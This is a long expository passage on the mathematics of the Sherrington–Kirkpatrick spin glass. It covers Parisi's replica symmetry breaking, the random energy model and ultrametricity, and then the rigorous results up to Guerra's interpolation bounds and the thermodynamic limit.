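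Kistler (2023) told a seminar in Oxford that the replica method is "dramatically flawed" mathematically, and that this procedure carries out two of its three steps rigorously. The procedure does not yet give the free energy of a large system. For $N=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1$, the first factor contributes about −400,000 to $\log Z_N$, but $\log Z_N$ is about 9,400, so the average over $X$ has to more than cancel that contribution. Goetz Kersting pointed out that smaller variances also work, as long as the covariances remain valid, and this reduces the cancellation. How the average behaves as $N\to\infty$ is still unknown, and Kistler expects that determining it rigorously may not be simple.

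## Parisi's repair and what it predicted, 1978 to 1987

In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless used the replica calculation itself to test the assumption that all overlaps are equal, which Thouless had blamed for the negative entropy. The replica-symmetric (RS) matrix is a stationary point of $\Phi_n(q)$, and they calculated how $\Phi_n$ changes when the overlaps differ slightly.

### The direction in which the symmetric solution fails

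Change each overlap from $q$ to $q+\varepsilon v_{ab}$ and expand $\Phi_n$ to second order in $\varepsilon$. Because the copies are interchangeable, the second derivatives take only three values, depending on whether the two pairs of copies involved are identical, share one copy or share none. After division by $-\beta^2$ and in the limit $n\to0$, the three values are

$$A=1-\beta^2(1-q^2),\qquad B=-\beta^2(q-q^2),\qquad C=-\beta^2(r-q^2),$$

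where $r=\mathbb E_z\tanh^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$.

Morone and colleagues go through the possible directions and find that the dangerous ones redistribute overlap among the copies while leaving each copy's total unchanged, so that $\sum_b v_{ab}=0$ for every $a$. With four copies, for example, one can raise $q_{12}$ and $q_{34}$ and lower $q_{13}$ and $q_{24}$ by the same amount. The curvature in such a direction is $A-2B+C=1-\beta^2(1-2q+r)$. Since $q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$ and $1-\tanh^2=\operatorname{sech}^2$, the symmetric solution is stable when

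$$\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\le1 .$$

The values of $\beta$ and $h$ at which the two sides are equal form the de Almeida–Thouless (AT) line.

The condition can also be understood without replicas. A small extra field on one spin changes that spin's average in proportion to $\operatorname{sech}^2$ of the total field on it. The couplings transmit the change to all the other spins with random signs, and each step multiplies the mean squared change by the left-hand side of the condition. If this factor exceeds 1, a small change grows as it spreads.

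Without a field, $q=0$ up to $\beta=1$ and the left-hand side is $\beta^2$, so stability ends exactly where the spins are supposed to freeze. At $\beta=2$ the solution has $q\approx0.53$ and the left-hand side is about 1.36. A field moves the argument of $\operatorname{sech}^4$ away from zero, which makes the function smaller, so a strong enough field restores stability at any given temperature.

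The test relies on the same doubtful continuation as the rest of the method. The number of redistributing directions is $n(n-3)/2$, which is negative for $n$ between 0 and 3. In *On the replica approach for statistical mechanics of random system*, Parisi, whose sign convention has him look for minima, admits that for fractional $n$ the link between a non-negative spectrum and a genuine minimum is only assumed. He also notes that at low temperature the continued spectrum turns negative only when $n$ falls below some value between 0 and 1, so calculations at $n=1,2,3,\dots$ do not reveal the instability.

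A replacement therefore had to correct the entropy and pass the stability test. In *A solution of Sherrington Kirkpatrick model for Ising spin glass*, De Dominicis and Garel (1979) gave a solution that is a special limit of Parisi's scheme. Its entropy is acceptable near zero temperature, but the solution is unstable throughout the low-temperature phase.

### Blocks within blocks

Parisi's idea was to divide the $n$ copies into $n/m$ blocks of $m$ copies each. Two copies in the same block have overlap $q_1$, and two copies in different blocks have a smaller overlap $q_0$. For four copies in blocks of two, the matrix is

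$$\begin{pmatrix}0&q_1&q_0&q_0\\ q_1&0&q_0&q_0\\ q_0&q_0&0&q_1\\ q_0&q_0&q_1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries play no role. Each row has $m-1$ entries equal to $q_1$ and $n-m$ equal to $q_0$, so these values make up the fractions

$$\frac{m-1}{n-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n-m}{n-1}$$

of the off-diagonal entries. With six copies in blocks of three, the fractions are 2/5 and 3/5. As $n$ goes to zero they become $1-m$ and $m$. For both to remain between 0 and 1, the block size $m$, which began as a whole number between 1 and $n$, has to become a real number between 0 and 1. A block of 0.3 copies has no literal meaning, but the fractions 0.7 and 0.3 are perfectly good probabilities.

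The rest of the calculation proceeds as in the symmetric case, with one Gaussian variable for each level of blocks. It gives

$$\frac{\beta^2}{4}\big[1-2q_1+(1-m)q_1^2+mq_0^2\big]+\frac1m\,\mathbb E_z\log\mathbb E_y\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt{q_0}\,z+\beta\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,y+h)\big]^m .$$

The exponent $m$ interpolates between averaging the logarithm over $y$, as $m\to0$, and taking the logarithm of the average over $y$, at $m=1$. Both limits recover the RS formula, with $q=q_1$ at $m=0$ and $q=q_0$ at $m=1$. One then minimises over $q_0$, $q_1$ and $m$, by the same reversed rule as before. Below the AT line the minimising $m$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

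One step of replica symmetry breaking reduces the errors but does not eliminate them. Morone and colleagues report that the zero-temperature entropy rises to about −0.01. Near the critical temperature, the negative curvature shrinks to a ninth of its former size. The obvious remedy is to repeat the step, dividing each block into sub-blocks with a still larger overlap.

Parisi explains that the symmetry can be broken repeatedly without end because the number of copies goes to zero. Breaking the symmetry normally leaves a smaller group of permutations, here those that shuffle copies within blocks or shuffle whole blocks. But when $n\to0$, the number of blocks, $n/m$, also goes to zero. The permutations of the blocks are then permutations of zero objects, which is the group one started with, so it can be broken again in the same way.

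After $k$ steps there are overlaps $q_0\le q_1\le\dots\le q_k$ and block sizes $0<m_1<\dots<m_k<1$. They define a staircase function $q(x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, equal to $q_i$ between $m_i$ and $m_{i+1}$ (with $m_0=0$ and $m_{k+1}=1$). As $k$ grows, the staircase can approach any non-decreasing function. This is the sense in which Parisi (1979), in *Infinite Number of Order Parameters for Spin-Glasses*, concluded that a single number $q$ cannot describe the low-temperature phase. The free energy becomes the smallest value, over all such functions, of

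$$\mathcal P(q)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[1-2q(1)+\int_0^1q(x)^2\,dx\Big]+\mathbb E_z f\big(0,\;h+\beta\sqrt{q(0)}\,z\big).$$

Here $f$ replaces the nested averages. It starts from $f(1,y)=\log(2\cosh y)$, and one follows it from $x=1$ down to $x=0$ by solving

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\frac{dq}{dx}\Big[\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial y^2}+x\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\Big)^2\Big].$$

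At a jump of the staircase, this equation reduces to the operation in the one-step formula, which raises a quantity to a power, averages it over a Gaussian, takes the logarithm and divides by the power.

Parisi (1980) computed a sequence of approximate solutions for the SK model along these lines. The results settle down quickly:

| Steps of breaking | Ground-state energy per spin | Entropy per spin at zero temperature |
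|---|---|---|
| 0 (RS) | −0.798 | −0.159 |
| 1 | −0.765 | about −0.01 |
| infinitely many | −0.7632 | 0 |

The first step removes more than nine tenths of the error in the energy. Montanari quotes a modern evaluation of the full formula, −0.763168 in the sign convention used here, with an uncertainty of two in the last digit. The early numerical estimate of −0.76 agrees with this value but is too coarse to distinguish the full formula from a single step. Janiš (2015), in *Introduction to Mean-Field Theory of Spin Glass Models*, calls the full solution marginally stable, meaning that the smallest curvature is zero rather than positive.

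None of this explained why the overlaps should form nested blocks. A matrix can break replica symmetry in many other ways, and Parisi had chosen one that let him take $n$ to zero.

### A model whose answer is known

The random energy model, which Bernard Derrida proposed in 1980, can be solved with and without replicas. In its original form, the $2^N$ energies are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $N/2$. Energies in the SK model have almost the same variance, but they are correlated. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024), in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models*, relate the two models through a family in which the energy is a sum over products of $p$ spins. Two configurations with overlap $R$ then have energies with covariance of about $\frac N2R^p$. The SK model is the case $p=2$, and as $p$ grows the covariance vanishes for any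 two configurations that are neither identical nor exact opposites.

The true free energy follows from counting. The expected number of configurations with energy near $-\epsilon N$ is about

$$2^Ne^{-\epsilon^2N}=e^{N(\log2-\epsilon^2)} .$$

For $\epsilon<\sqrt{\log2}\approx0.833$ this number is exponentially large, and the actual number is close to it. For larger $\epsilon$ it is exponentially small, and a typical sample has no such configurations at all. The free energy is therefore the maximum of $\log2-\epsilon^2+\beta\epsilon$ over $\epsilon$ between 0 and $\sqrt{\log2}$. Without the upper limit the maximum would be at $\epsilon=\beta/2$. This is allowed as long as $\beta$ does not exceed $\beta_c=2\sqrt{\log2}\approx1.665$, and beyond that the system is stuck at the lowest energies available:

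$$\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N=\begin{cases}\log2+\beta^2/4 & \text{for }\beta\le\beta_c,\\[2pt] \beta\sqrt{\log2} & \text{for }\beta>\beta_c.\end{cases}$$

Olivieri and Picco (1984) proved in *On the Existence of Thermodynamics for the Random Energy Model* that the free energy converges at every temperature, for almost every sample.

In the replica calculation, two copies either share a configuration or have independent energies. If all $n$ copies sit in different configurations, $\mathbb EZ_N^n$ is about $e^{nN(\log2+\beta^2/4)}$, and this symmetric choice gives a free energy of $\log2+\beta^2/4$ at every temperature. At $\beta=3$ this is 2.943, while the true free energy is 2.498. The implied entropy, $\log2-\beta^2/4$, is then about −1.56, much further below zero than in the SK model.

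Now let the copies form $n/m$ blocks, with all $m$ copies of a block in one configuration and different blocks in different ones. A block contributes $2^N$ choices of configuration and an average of $e^{-m\beta E}$, which is $e^{m^2\beta^2N/4}$. So

$$\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb EZ_N^n\approx\frac1n\cdot\frac nm\Big(\log2+\frac{m^2\beta^2}{4}\Big)=\frac{\log2}{m}+\frac{m\beta^2}{4}.$$

The expression no longer depends on the number of copies. Minimising over $m$ gives $m=\beta_c/\beta$ and the correct value, $\beta\sqrt{\log2}$. At $\beta=3$ the block size is 0.555 and the two terms are 1.249 each, which sum to 2.498. For $\beta<\beta_c$ the minimum would lie above $m=1$, outside the permitted range, so the best choice is $m=1$ and the blocks disappear. Further steps of breaking do not change the result here.

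The block size also equals $n_c=\beta_c/\beta$, the value of $n$ at which Ogure and Kabashima found that the formula for whole-number $n$ stops being valid in their version of the model.

Derrida and Mottishaw show how a fractional block can arise from sound mathematics. They treat a version in which the energies are independently scattered random points, and write $Z(\beta)$ for the partition function at inverse temperature $\beta$. For whole $n$ they prove that

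$$\mathbb EZ(\beta)^n=\sum_{\mu=1}^n\binom{n-1}{\mu-1}\,\mathbb EZ(\mu\beta)\;\mathbb EZ(\beta)^{n-\mu}.$$

The formula singles out one copy and sorts the terms by $\mu$, the number of copies, including that one, that share its configuration. For negative real $n$, an exact formula of the same shape holds, with an integral over complex $\mu$ in place of the sum. When $N$ is large, the integral comes almost entirely from the neighbourhood of $\mu=\beta_c/\beta$, Parisi's block size. The two had already reached a similar conclusion for the original model in *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (2014). With an integral in place of the sum, a block size of 0.555 is a point at which to evaluate the integral, so it need not be interpreted as a number of copies.

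Small changes to the model, however, break the original scheme. Derrida and Mottishaw find that the statistics of the overlaps change if the energies can take only whole-number values. To reproduce these statistics with replicas, they need blocks whose sizes fluctuate and take complex values. They suspect that the same happens in other systems with discrete energies, among them the perceptron with ±1 weights. The random energy model also could not confirm the full scheme for SK, which needs infinitely many steps. Janiš recalls hopes of reaching finite $p$ by expanding in $1/p$ around $p=\infty$, but finds that the expansion gives a negative entropy at zero temperature for every finite $p$.

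### Pure states, random weights and a tree

By the mid-1980s Marc Mézard, Parisi, Miguel Virasoro and their colleagues had worked out what the function $q(x)$ describes. Their explanation uses pure states, within which different spins are nearly independent in a mean-field model. An ordinary magnet below its critical temperature and without a field has two pure states, one mostly up and one mostly down, and its Gibbs measure is a mixture of both. In their interpretation, the SK model at low temperature has infinitely many pure states, and state $\alpha$ has a random weight $w_\alpha$ that depends on the couplings.

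The overlap of two replicas drawn from the Gibbs measure then depends on which states they come from. In the replica calculation, the disorder-averaged probability of a given overlap is the fraction of matrix entries with that value. With one step of replica symmetry breaking, the overlap is $q_1$ with probability $1-m$ and $q_0$ with probability $m$. In general, $q(x)$ has the same distribution as the overlap when $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Parisi's order parameter is therefore a probability distribution that can be measured in a simulation.

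The random energy model is a simple example of this, because its pure states are single configurations. At low temperature two replicas either coincide or have overlap near 0. They coincide with average probability $1-m$, where $m=\beta_c/\beta$, which is 0.445 at $\beta=3$. In a particular sample the probability is $Y=\sum_\alpha w_\alpha^2$. According to the replica calculation, $Y$ has variance $m(1-m)/3$ however large the system, so its standard deviation at $\beta=3$ is 0.29. The overlap distribution therefore differs between large samples, even though nearly all of them have the same free energy per spin. Derrida and Gérard Toulouse confirmed these statistics in 1985 without using replicas.

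The fluctuations come from the lowest few energies. Near the bottom of the spectrum, the density of configurations grows like $e^{\beta_cE}$, and the gaps between neighbouring levels are of order one, not of order $N$. Each configuration's weight is proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, so a few configurations carry most of the probability, and their shares vary from sample to sample. The density of the unnormalised weights $w=e^{-\beta E}$ is proportional to $w^{-1-m}$, with $m=\beta_c/\beta$. The normalised weights follow what mathematicians call a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. For the SK model, the theory predicts the same kind of weights for pure states instead of configurations.

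The nested blocks also constrain the overlaps among any three replicas. If replicas 1 and 2 share a block that does not contain replica 3, both have the same overlap with replica 3. The three overlaps might be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, but not 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. This property, called ultrametricity, means that the pure states can be arranged as the leaves of a tree, with the overlap of two states set by the level at which their branches meet.

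This derivation is weak evidence for a tree in the SK model because the matrix already assumed one. The support for the tree was indirect, in that assuming it gave sensible energies and entropies where the symmetric assumption did not. Derrida's generalised random energy model is also a weak test of the geometry, because its energies are correlated along a tree by construction. Mathematicians could still use it to check the calculations, and the review *Rigorous results on some simple spin glass models* reports that the proofs for this class of models confirm the replica answers.

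### Four statements to prove

In 1987 Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro collected the theory in a book, *Spin Glass Theory and Beyond*. Chatterjee restates its core as mathematical claims about the limit $N\to\infty$, none of which mentions a replica in the physicists' sense. For the SK model, and with the phase boundary in the form that de Almeida and Thouless predicted, they are:

1. **The free energy.** $F_N$ converges to the minimum of $\mathcal P(q)$ over all non-decreasing functions $q(x)$ from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself.
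2. **The phase boundary.** If $\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\operatorname{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\le1$, with $q$ the replica-symmetric solution, then the limit is $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ and the overlap of two independent draws from the Gibbs measure concentrates at $q$. If the condition fails, the overlap takes many values.
3. **Ultrametricity.** Three independent draws satisfy $R_{1,2}\ge\min(R_{1,3},R_{2,3})$, up to an error that vanishes as $N$ grows, with probability tending to 1.
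4. **Pure states.** In the low-temperature phase the Gibbs measure splits into infinitely many pure states, whose weights follow a Poisson–Dirichlet distribution. The weights of whole branches of the tree follow a hierarchical version of it, which David Ruelle described mathematically in 1987.

Without an external field, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so each state has a mirror image and the statements about overlaps apply to their absolute values.

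## The first theorems and Guerra's bound, 1987 to 2003

None of the four statements had a proof when the book appeared in 1987. That year, Aizenman, Lebowitz and Ruelle (1987), in *Some Rigorous Results on the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Spin Glass Model*, reported that they had found no complete treatment even of the high-temperature phase, which physicists considered trivial. They supplied one for the SK model without a field, and proved that for $\beta<1$

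$$\lim_{N\to\infty}F_N=\log2+\frac{\beta^2}{4}.$$

This is the annealed value, and also the RS formula at $q=0$.

### The second moment at high temperature

Jensen's inequality already makes the annealed value an upper bound. For the lower bound, one has to exclude the situation in the earlier two-valued example, where a few rare samples supply almost all of the average of $Z$. A second-moment argument does this by comparing $\mathbb EZ_N^2$ with $(\mathbb EZ_N)^2$. The square $Z_N^2$ is a sum over pairs of configurations, and the correlation between two energies depends only on the overlap $R$, so

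$$\frac{\mathbb EZ_N^2}{(\mathbb EZ_N)^2}=e^{-\beta^2/2}\;\mathbb E_{\text{unif}}\,e^{N\beta^2R^2/2}.$$

Here $\mathbb E_{\text{unif}}$ averages over two configurations chosen uniformly at random. Their overlap is an average of $N$ coin flips, so $\sqrt N R$ is close to a standard Gaussian variable $z$. The average of $e^{\beta^2z^2/2}$ is $1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ for $\beta<1$ and infinite otherwise. For $\beta<1$ the ratio therefore tends to $e^{-\beta^2/2}/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, which is about 1.21 at $\beta=0.8$.

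When the ratio $\mathbb EZ_N^2/(\mathbb EZ_N)^2$ is bounded, the Paley–Zygmund inequality shows that $Z_N$ is at least half its mean in a positive fraction of samples. This fraction is at least $(\mathbb EZ_N)^2/(4\,\mathbb EZ_N^2)$, or about 0.21 at $\beta=0.8$. In these samples, $\frac1N\log Z_N$ falls short of the annealed value by at most $(\log2)/N$. Because $\frac1N\log Z_N$ is nearly the same in almost all samples, its typical value cannot be lower than in these.

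The argument fails for $\beta>1$. A fraction of about $e^{-N(R^2/2+R^4/12+\dots)}$ of all pairs have overlap near $R$, and each of these pairs has weight $e^{N\beta^2R^2/2}$. When $\beta\le1$, the product of the fraction and the weight decays exponentially in $N$ for every nonzero $R$. When $\beta>1$, the product grows exponentially for small nonzero $R$, and so does the ratio. At $\beta=1.2$ the ratio is about $e^{0.094N}$, so the inequality gives only an exponentially small lower bound on the probability.

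The failure of this argument does not prove the annealed formula wrong above $\beta=1$. Aizenman and colleagues could rule the formula out only for $\beta>2\sqrt{\log2}\approx1.67$, where its entropy, $\log2-\beta^2/4$, is negative. They also proved that the ground-state energy per spin is at most about −0.64, compared with numerical estimates of −0.76.

Their own proof for $\beta<1$ took a different route, which gives more information. They expanded $Z_N$ as a sum over closed loops of couplings, and showed that $\log Z_N-\log\mathbb EZ_N$ tends to a Gaussian variable with variance

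$$v=-\tfrac12\big[\log(1-\beta^2)+\beta^2\big]$$

and mean $-v/2$. At $\beta=0.8$ the standard deviation is 0.44. The total $\log Z_N$ of a million spins thus varies from sample to sample by less than one unit. The variance diverges as $\beta$ approaches 1.

They could not have obtained this limit from the moments of $Z_N$. The limiting distribution of $Z_N/\mathbb EZ_N$ is log-normal, and the earlier counterexample showed that whole-number moments do not determine a log-normal distribution. Also, for each $\beta$ the moments of $Z_N/\mathbb EZ_N$ above a certain order diverge as $N$ grows.

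### If the order parameter did not fluctuate

In 1991 the mathematicians Leonid Pastur and Maria Shcherbina found a theorem that bears on low temperatures. It concerns the quantity

$$\bar q_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\langle\sigma_i\rangle^2 ,$$

where angle brackets denote the average over the Gibbs measure of one sample. This is the mean overlap of two independent draws from that sample. In Chatterjee's formulation, if the variance of $\bar q_N$ between samples tends to zero, then the free energy converges to the RS value.

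The theorem is most useful in its contrapositive form. At low temperature the RS formula predicts a negative entropy, so it cannot be right there, and the order parameter must therefore keep varying from sample to sample, however large the system. Parisi's theory had predicted this variation, but the conclusion does not depend on his formula. It does not show how $\bar q_N$ varies, and it gives no evidence for a tree of pure states.

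Pastur and Shcherbina slightly modified the Hamiltonian. Some modification is necessary without a field, because the symmetry under reversing every spin makes $\bar q_N$ zero in every sample at every temperature.

### Adding one spin

Adding a single spin to the system shows how a constant order parameter is connected to the RS formula. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro introduced this approach, called the cavity method, in 1986 as an alternative to replicas.

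Take a system of $N$ spins and add a spin $\sigma_0$ with fresh couplings $g_{0i}$. The total field on the new spin is

$$h+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N g_{0i}\sigma_i .$$

The new couplings are independent of the old system. Over the choice of these couplings, the Gibbs average of this field is therefore distributed like $h+\beta\sqrt q\,z$, where $q$ is the order parameter and $z$ a standard Gaussian variable. If the old spins are nearly uncorrelated, the field fluctuates around its average like a Gaussian variable with variance $\beta^2(1-q)$. Summing over the two values of $\sigma_0$ then multiplies the partition function by

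$$2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\;e^{\beta^2(1-q)/2}.$$

There is one correction. In the larger system the couplings carry a factor $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$. This slightly weakens the interactions among the old spins and lowers the average of $\log Z$ by about $\beta^2(1-q^2)/4$. Altogether,

$$\mathbb E\log Z_{N+1}-\mathbb E\log Z_N\approx\mathbb E_z\log\big[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)\big]+\frac{\beta^2(1-q)}{2}-\frac{\beta^2(1-q^2)}{4}=\mathrm{RS}(q).$$

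If each added spin contributes $\mathrm{RS}(q)$, the free energy per spin is $\mathrm{RS}(q)$. The average of the new spin is $\tanh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$. Since the new spin is no different from the others, $q$ must equal $\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)$, which is the equation Sherrington and Kirkpatrick obtained with replicas.

The calculation assumes that the overlap of two draws is nearly the same number $q$ in every sample. At low temperature, the physicists replaced this assumption with the full picture of pure states and recovered Parisi's formula. Panchenko (2014) explains in *Introduction to the SK Model* that later proofs use ideas similar to this approach, but that mathematicians first had to prove the properties the physicists had assumed.

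### Talagrand's programme

Talagrand entered the subject with "The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model: a challenge for mathematicians" (1998). Chatterjee identifies two lasting themes in the paper. The first is that mathematicians should study the random Gibbs measure and its overlaps as well as the free energy. The second is that they should replace the replica trick with inequalities, using the cavity method as an induction on $N$.

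The difference from the physicists' cavity method lies in the treatment of errors. Talagrand had to prove that the overlap concentrates and keep track of every approximation. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the mean squared distance of the overlap from $q$. By isolating one spin and bounding its influence on the others, one arrives at an inequality of roughly the form

$$\varepsilon_N\le c\,\beta^2\varepsilon_N+\frac CN ,$$

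with constants $c$ and $C$ that do not depend on $N$. When $c\beta^2$ is less than 1, $\varepsilon_N$ can be at most of order $1/N$. The overlap then concentrates, and the cavity calculation becomes a proof.

The 1998 paper used ideas of this kind to prove the RS formula at small $\beta$ with a field, and Talagrand gave a fuller treatment in 2002. As Chatterjee states the result, there is a number $\beta_0>0$ such that the formula holds for every field $h>0$ and every $\beta\le\beta_0$. This extended the 1987 result to a case where $q$ is nonzero. But the inequality does not restrict $\varepsilon_N$ when $c\beta^2$ exceeds 1, although the physicists' RS phase extends to larger $\beta$.

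### From coupled spins to independent ones

Around 2001, Guerra found an inequality that holds at every temperature. He derived it by interpolating between the SK model and an easily solved model in which the spins do not interact and each has its own random field.

Fix a number $q$ between 0 and 1, and let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be standard Gaussian variables, independent of each other and of the couplings. For $0\le t\le1$, define

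$$Z_t=\sum_\sigma\exp\Big(\beta\sqrt{\frac tN}\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j+\beta\sqrt{(1-t)q}\,\sum_i z_i\sigma_i+h\sum_i\sigma_i\Big),\qquad \varphi(t)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\log Z_t .$$

At $t=1$ the random fields vanish and $\varphi(1)=F_N$. At $t=0$ the couplings vanish, the sum splits into $N$ identical factors, and $\varphi(0)=\mathbb E_z\log[2\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z+h)]$, which is the last term of the RS formula. The random field is the one from the cavity calculation, where the rest of the system acts on each spin as a Gaussian field of variance $\beta^2q$.

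To compare the two ends, differentiate with respect to $t$. With $\langle\cdot\rangle_t$ for the Gibbs average at $t$,

$$\varphi'(t)=\frac1N\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\beta}{2\sqrt{tN}}\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_t-\frac{\beta\sqrt q}{2\sqrt{1-t}}\sum_i z_i\langle\sigma_i\rangle_t\Big].$$

Each term contains a Gaussian variable multiplied by something that depends on it. Integration by parts removes the factor, because a standard Gaussian variable $g$ satisfies $\mathbb E[g\,f(g)]=\mathbb E[f'(g)]$ for well-behaved functions $f$. The derivatives that it requires are

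$$\frac{\partial\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_t}{\partial g_{ij}}=\beta\sqrt{\frac tN}\,\big(1-\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_t^2\big),\qquad
\frac{\partial\langle\sigma_i\rangle_t}{\partial z_i}=\beta\sqrt{(1-t)q}\,\big(1-\langle\sigma_i\rangle_t^2\big).$$

The square roots of $t$ and $1-t$ cancel, which leaves

$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{2N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb E\big(1-\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_t^2\big)-\frac{\beta^2q}{2N}\sum_i\mathbb E\big(1-\langle\sigma_i\rangle_t^2\big).$$

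Overlaps enter through the squares. The square of an average is the average of a product over two independent draws, so $\frac1N\sum_i\langle\sigma_i\rangle_t^2$ is the mean of the overlap $R$, and $\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle_t^2$ is the mean of $R^2$. Let $\mathbb E_t$ denote the average over both the disorder and two independent draws from the Gibbs measure at $t$. Then

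$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\big(1-\mathbb E_tR^2\big)-\frac{\beta^2q}{2}\big(1-\mathbb E_tR\big)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[(1-q)^2-\mathbb E_t(R-q)^2\Big].$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 gives an exact identity for every $N$:

$$F_N=\mathrm{RS}(q)-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\mathbb E_t(R-q)^2\,dt .$$

The subtracted term cannot be negative, so $F_N\le\mathrm{RS}(q)$ for every system size, temperature, field and $q$. The argument uses only two replicas, which are independent draws from a Gibbs measure, and it does not take the limit $n\to0$.

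In *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this calculation with one additional Gaussian field. They have also formalised the proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs by computer.

The best choice of $q$ improves on the annealed bound. At $\beta=2$ without a field, $q\approx0.53$ gives 1.585, while the annealed value is 1.693. Near $q=0$ the slope of $\mathrm{RS}(q)$ is about $\frac{\beta^2}{2}(1-\beta^2)q$, which is negative for every $\beta>1$, so the annealed formula is too high for all such $\beta$. This settles the range from 1 up to 1.67, which the entropy argument of 1987 could not decide. Dividing by $\beta$ and letting $\beta$ go to infinity shows that the mean ground-state energy per spin is never below $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx-0.798$, for any $N$. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had wrongly predicted that the energy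 equals this bound, and their solution also gave an impossible entropy.

The integral also measures the error in the RS formula. It vanishes in the limit only if the overlap concentrates at $q$ along almost the whole path. Proving the formula in some region therefore requires controlling the overlap along the path, as Talagrand's induction does for small $\beta$.

### Joining two systems

A bound on $F_N$ for every $N$ does not imply that $F_N$ converges. As with self-averaging, cutting the system into blocks proves convergence on a lattice but not for the SK model. Convergence for the SK model remained unproved until 2002, when Guerra and Toninelli proved it in *The Thermodynamic Limit in Mean Field Spin Glass Models* using a different path. The proof is short, but Panchenko remarks that "it took a while to find".

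Divide the $N$ spins into two groups of sizes $N'$ and $N''$. At one end of the path is the full SK model. At the other end, the two groups are separate SK models with fresh, independent couplings of their own. In between, a factor $\sqrt t$ multiplies the couplings of the full model, and a factor $\sqrt{1-t}$ multiplies those of the two separate models. Write $R'$ and $R''$ for the overlaps within the two groups. The same integration by parts gives

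$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\mathbb E_t\Big[\frac{N'}{N}R'^2+\frac{N''}{N}R''^2-R^2\Big],\qquad R=\frac{N'}{N}R'+\frac{N''}{N}R''.$$

The overall overlap is a weighted average of the two group overlaps. Because $x^2$ is a convex function, the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. With two equal groups and overlaps of 0.8 and 0.4, for example, $R^2$ is 0.36 and the average of the squares is 0.40. The derivative is therefore never negative, and

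$$N F_N\ge N'F_{N'}+N''F_{N''}.$$

Sequences with this property are called superadditive. By Fekete's lemma, $F_N$ converges to its supremum over all $N$, which is finite by the annealed bound. The average for any finite system is therefore a lower bound on the limit.

Convergence also holds for individual samples. The probability that $\frac{1}{\beta N}\log Z_N$ differs from its mean by more than $u$ is exponentially small in $Nu^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum over $N$, so with probability one the deviation exceeds $u$ for only finitely many $N$. Guerra and Toninelli also proved that the limit exists for models with products of $p$ spins for even $p$, and for couplings from any symmetric distribution with a finite fourth moment, such as ±1 coin flips.

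### Every level of Parisi's scheme

The RS bound uses one random field per spin. Guerra's *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* (2003) uses several fields per spin and averages over them one level at a time, which gives a bound for every staircase function in Parisi's scheme.

One step of symmetry breaking is enough to see the mechanism. Choose overlaps $q_0\le q_1$ and an exponent $m$ between 0 and 1. In the definition of $Z_t$, replace the random field on spin $i$ with

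$$\beta\sqrt{1-t}\,\big(\sqrt{q_0}\,z_i+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\;y_i\big),$$

where the $y_i$ are further independent Gaussian variables. Then replace $\varphi$ with

$$\varphi(t)=\frac{1}{mN}\,\mathbb E\log\mathbb E_y\big[Z_t^m\big],$$

where $\mathbb E_y$ averages over the $y_i$ alone. At $t=1$ there are no random fields, the power $m$ cancels against the factor $1/m$, and $\varphi(1)=F_N$. At $t=0$ the spins are independent and $\varphi(0)$ is the nested average in Parisi's one-step formula. The derivative is

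$$\varphi'(t)=\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Big[1-2q_1+(1-m)q_1^2+mq_0^2-(1-m)\,\mathbb E_t^{(1)}(R-q_1)^2-m\,\mathbb E_t^{(0)}(R-q_0)^2\Big].$$

The averages $\mathbb E_t^{(1)}$ and $\mathbb E_t^{(0)}$ both use two draws with the same couplings and the same $z_i$. In $\mathbb E_t^{(1)}$ the two draws also share the $y_i$, while in $\mathbb E_t^{(0)}$ each draw has its own. Both averages reweight the $y_i$ in proportion to $Z_t^m$. The first four terms in the bracket are those of Parisi's one-step formula. Dropping the two squares shows that this formula is an upper bound on $F_N$.

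In Guerra's proof, Parisi's fractional block size $m$ is just an exponent on the partition function. The condition $0\le m\le1$ keeps $m$ and $1-m$ nonnegative, so neither square enters with the wrong sign.

With $k$ steps there are $k+1$ fields per spin and $k+1$ squares. Their weights are the differences between successive block sizes, which are non-negative because the block sizes increase. Guerra relies on a continuity estimate to carry the bound over from staircases to every non-decreasing function $q(x)$. For every $N$,

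$$F_N\le\min_q\mathcal P(q).$$

Parisi's value of −0.7632 is therefore a proved lower bound on the mean ground-state energy per spin without a field. The RS bound has been checked by computer, but part of this argument has not, at least in the library of Agliari and colleagues, which assumes the derivative along the multi-level path.

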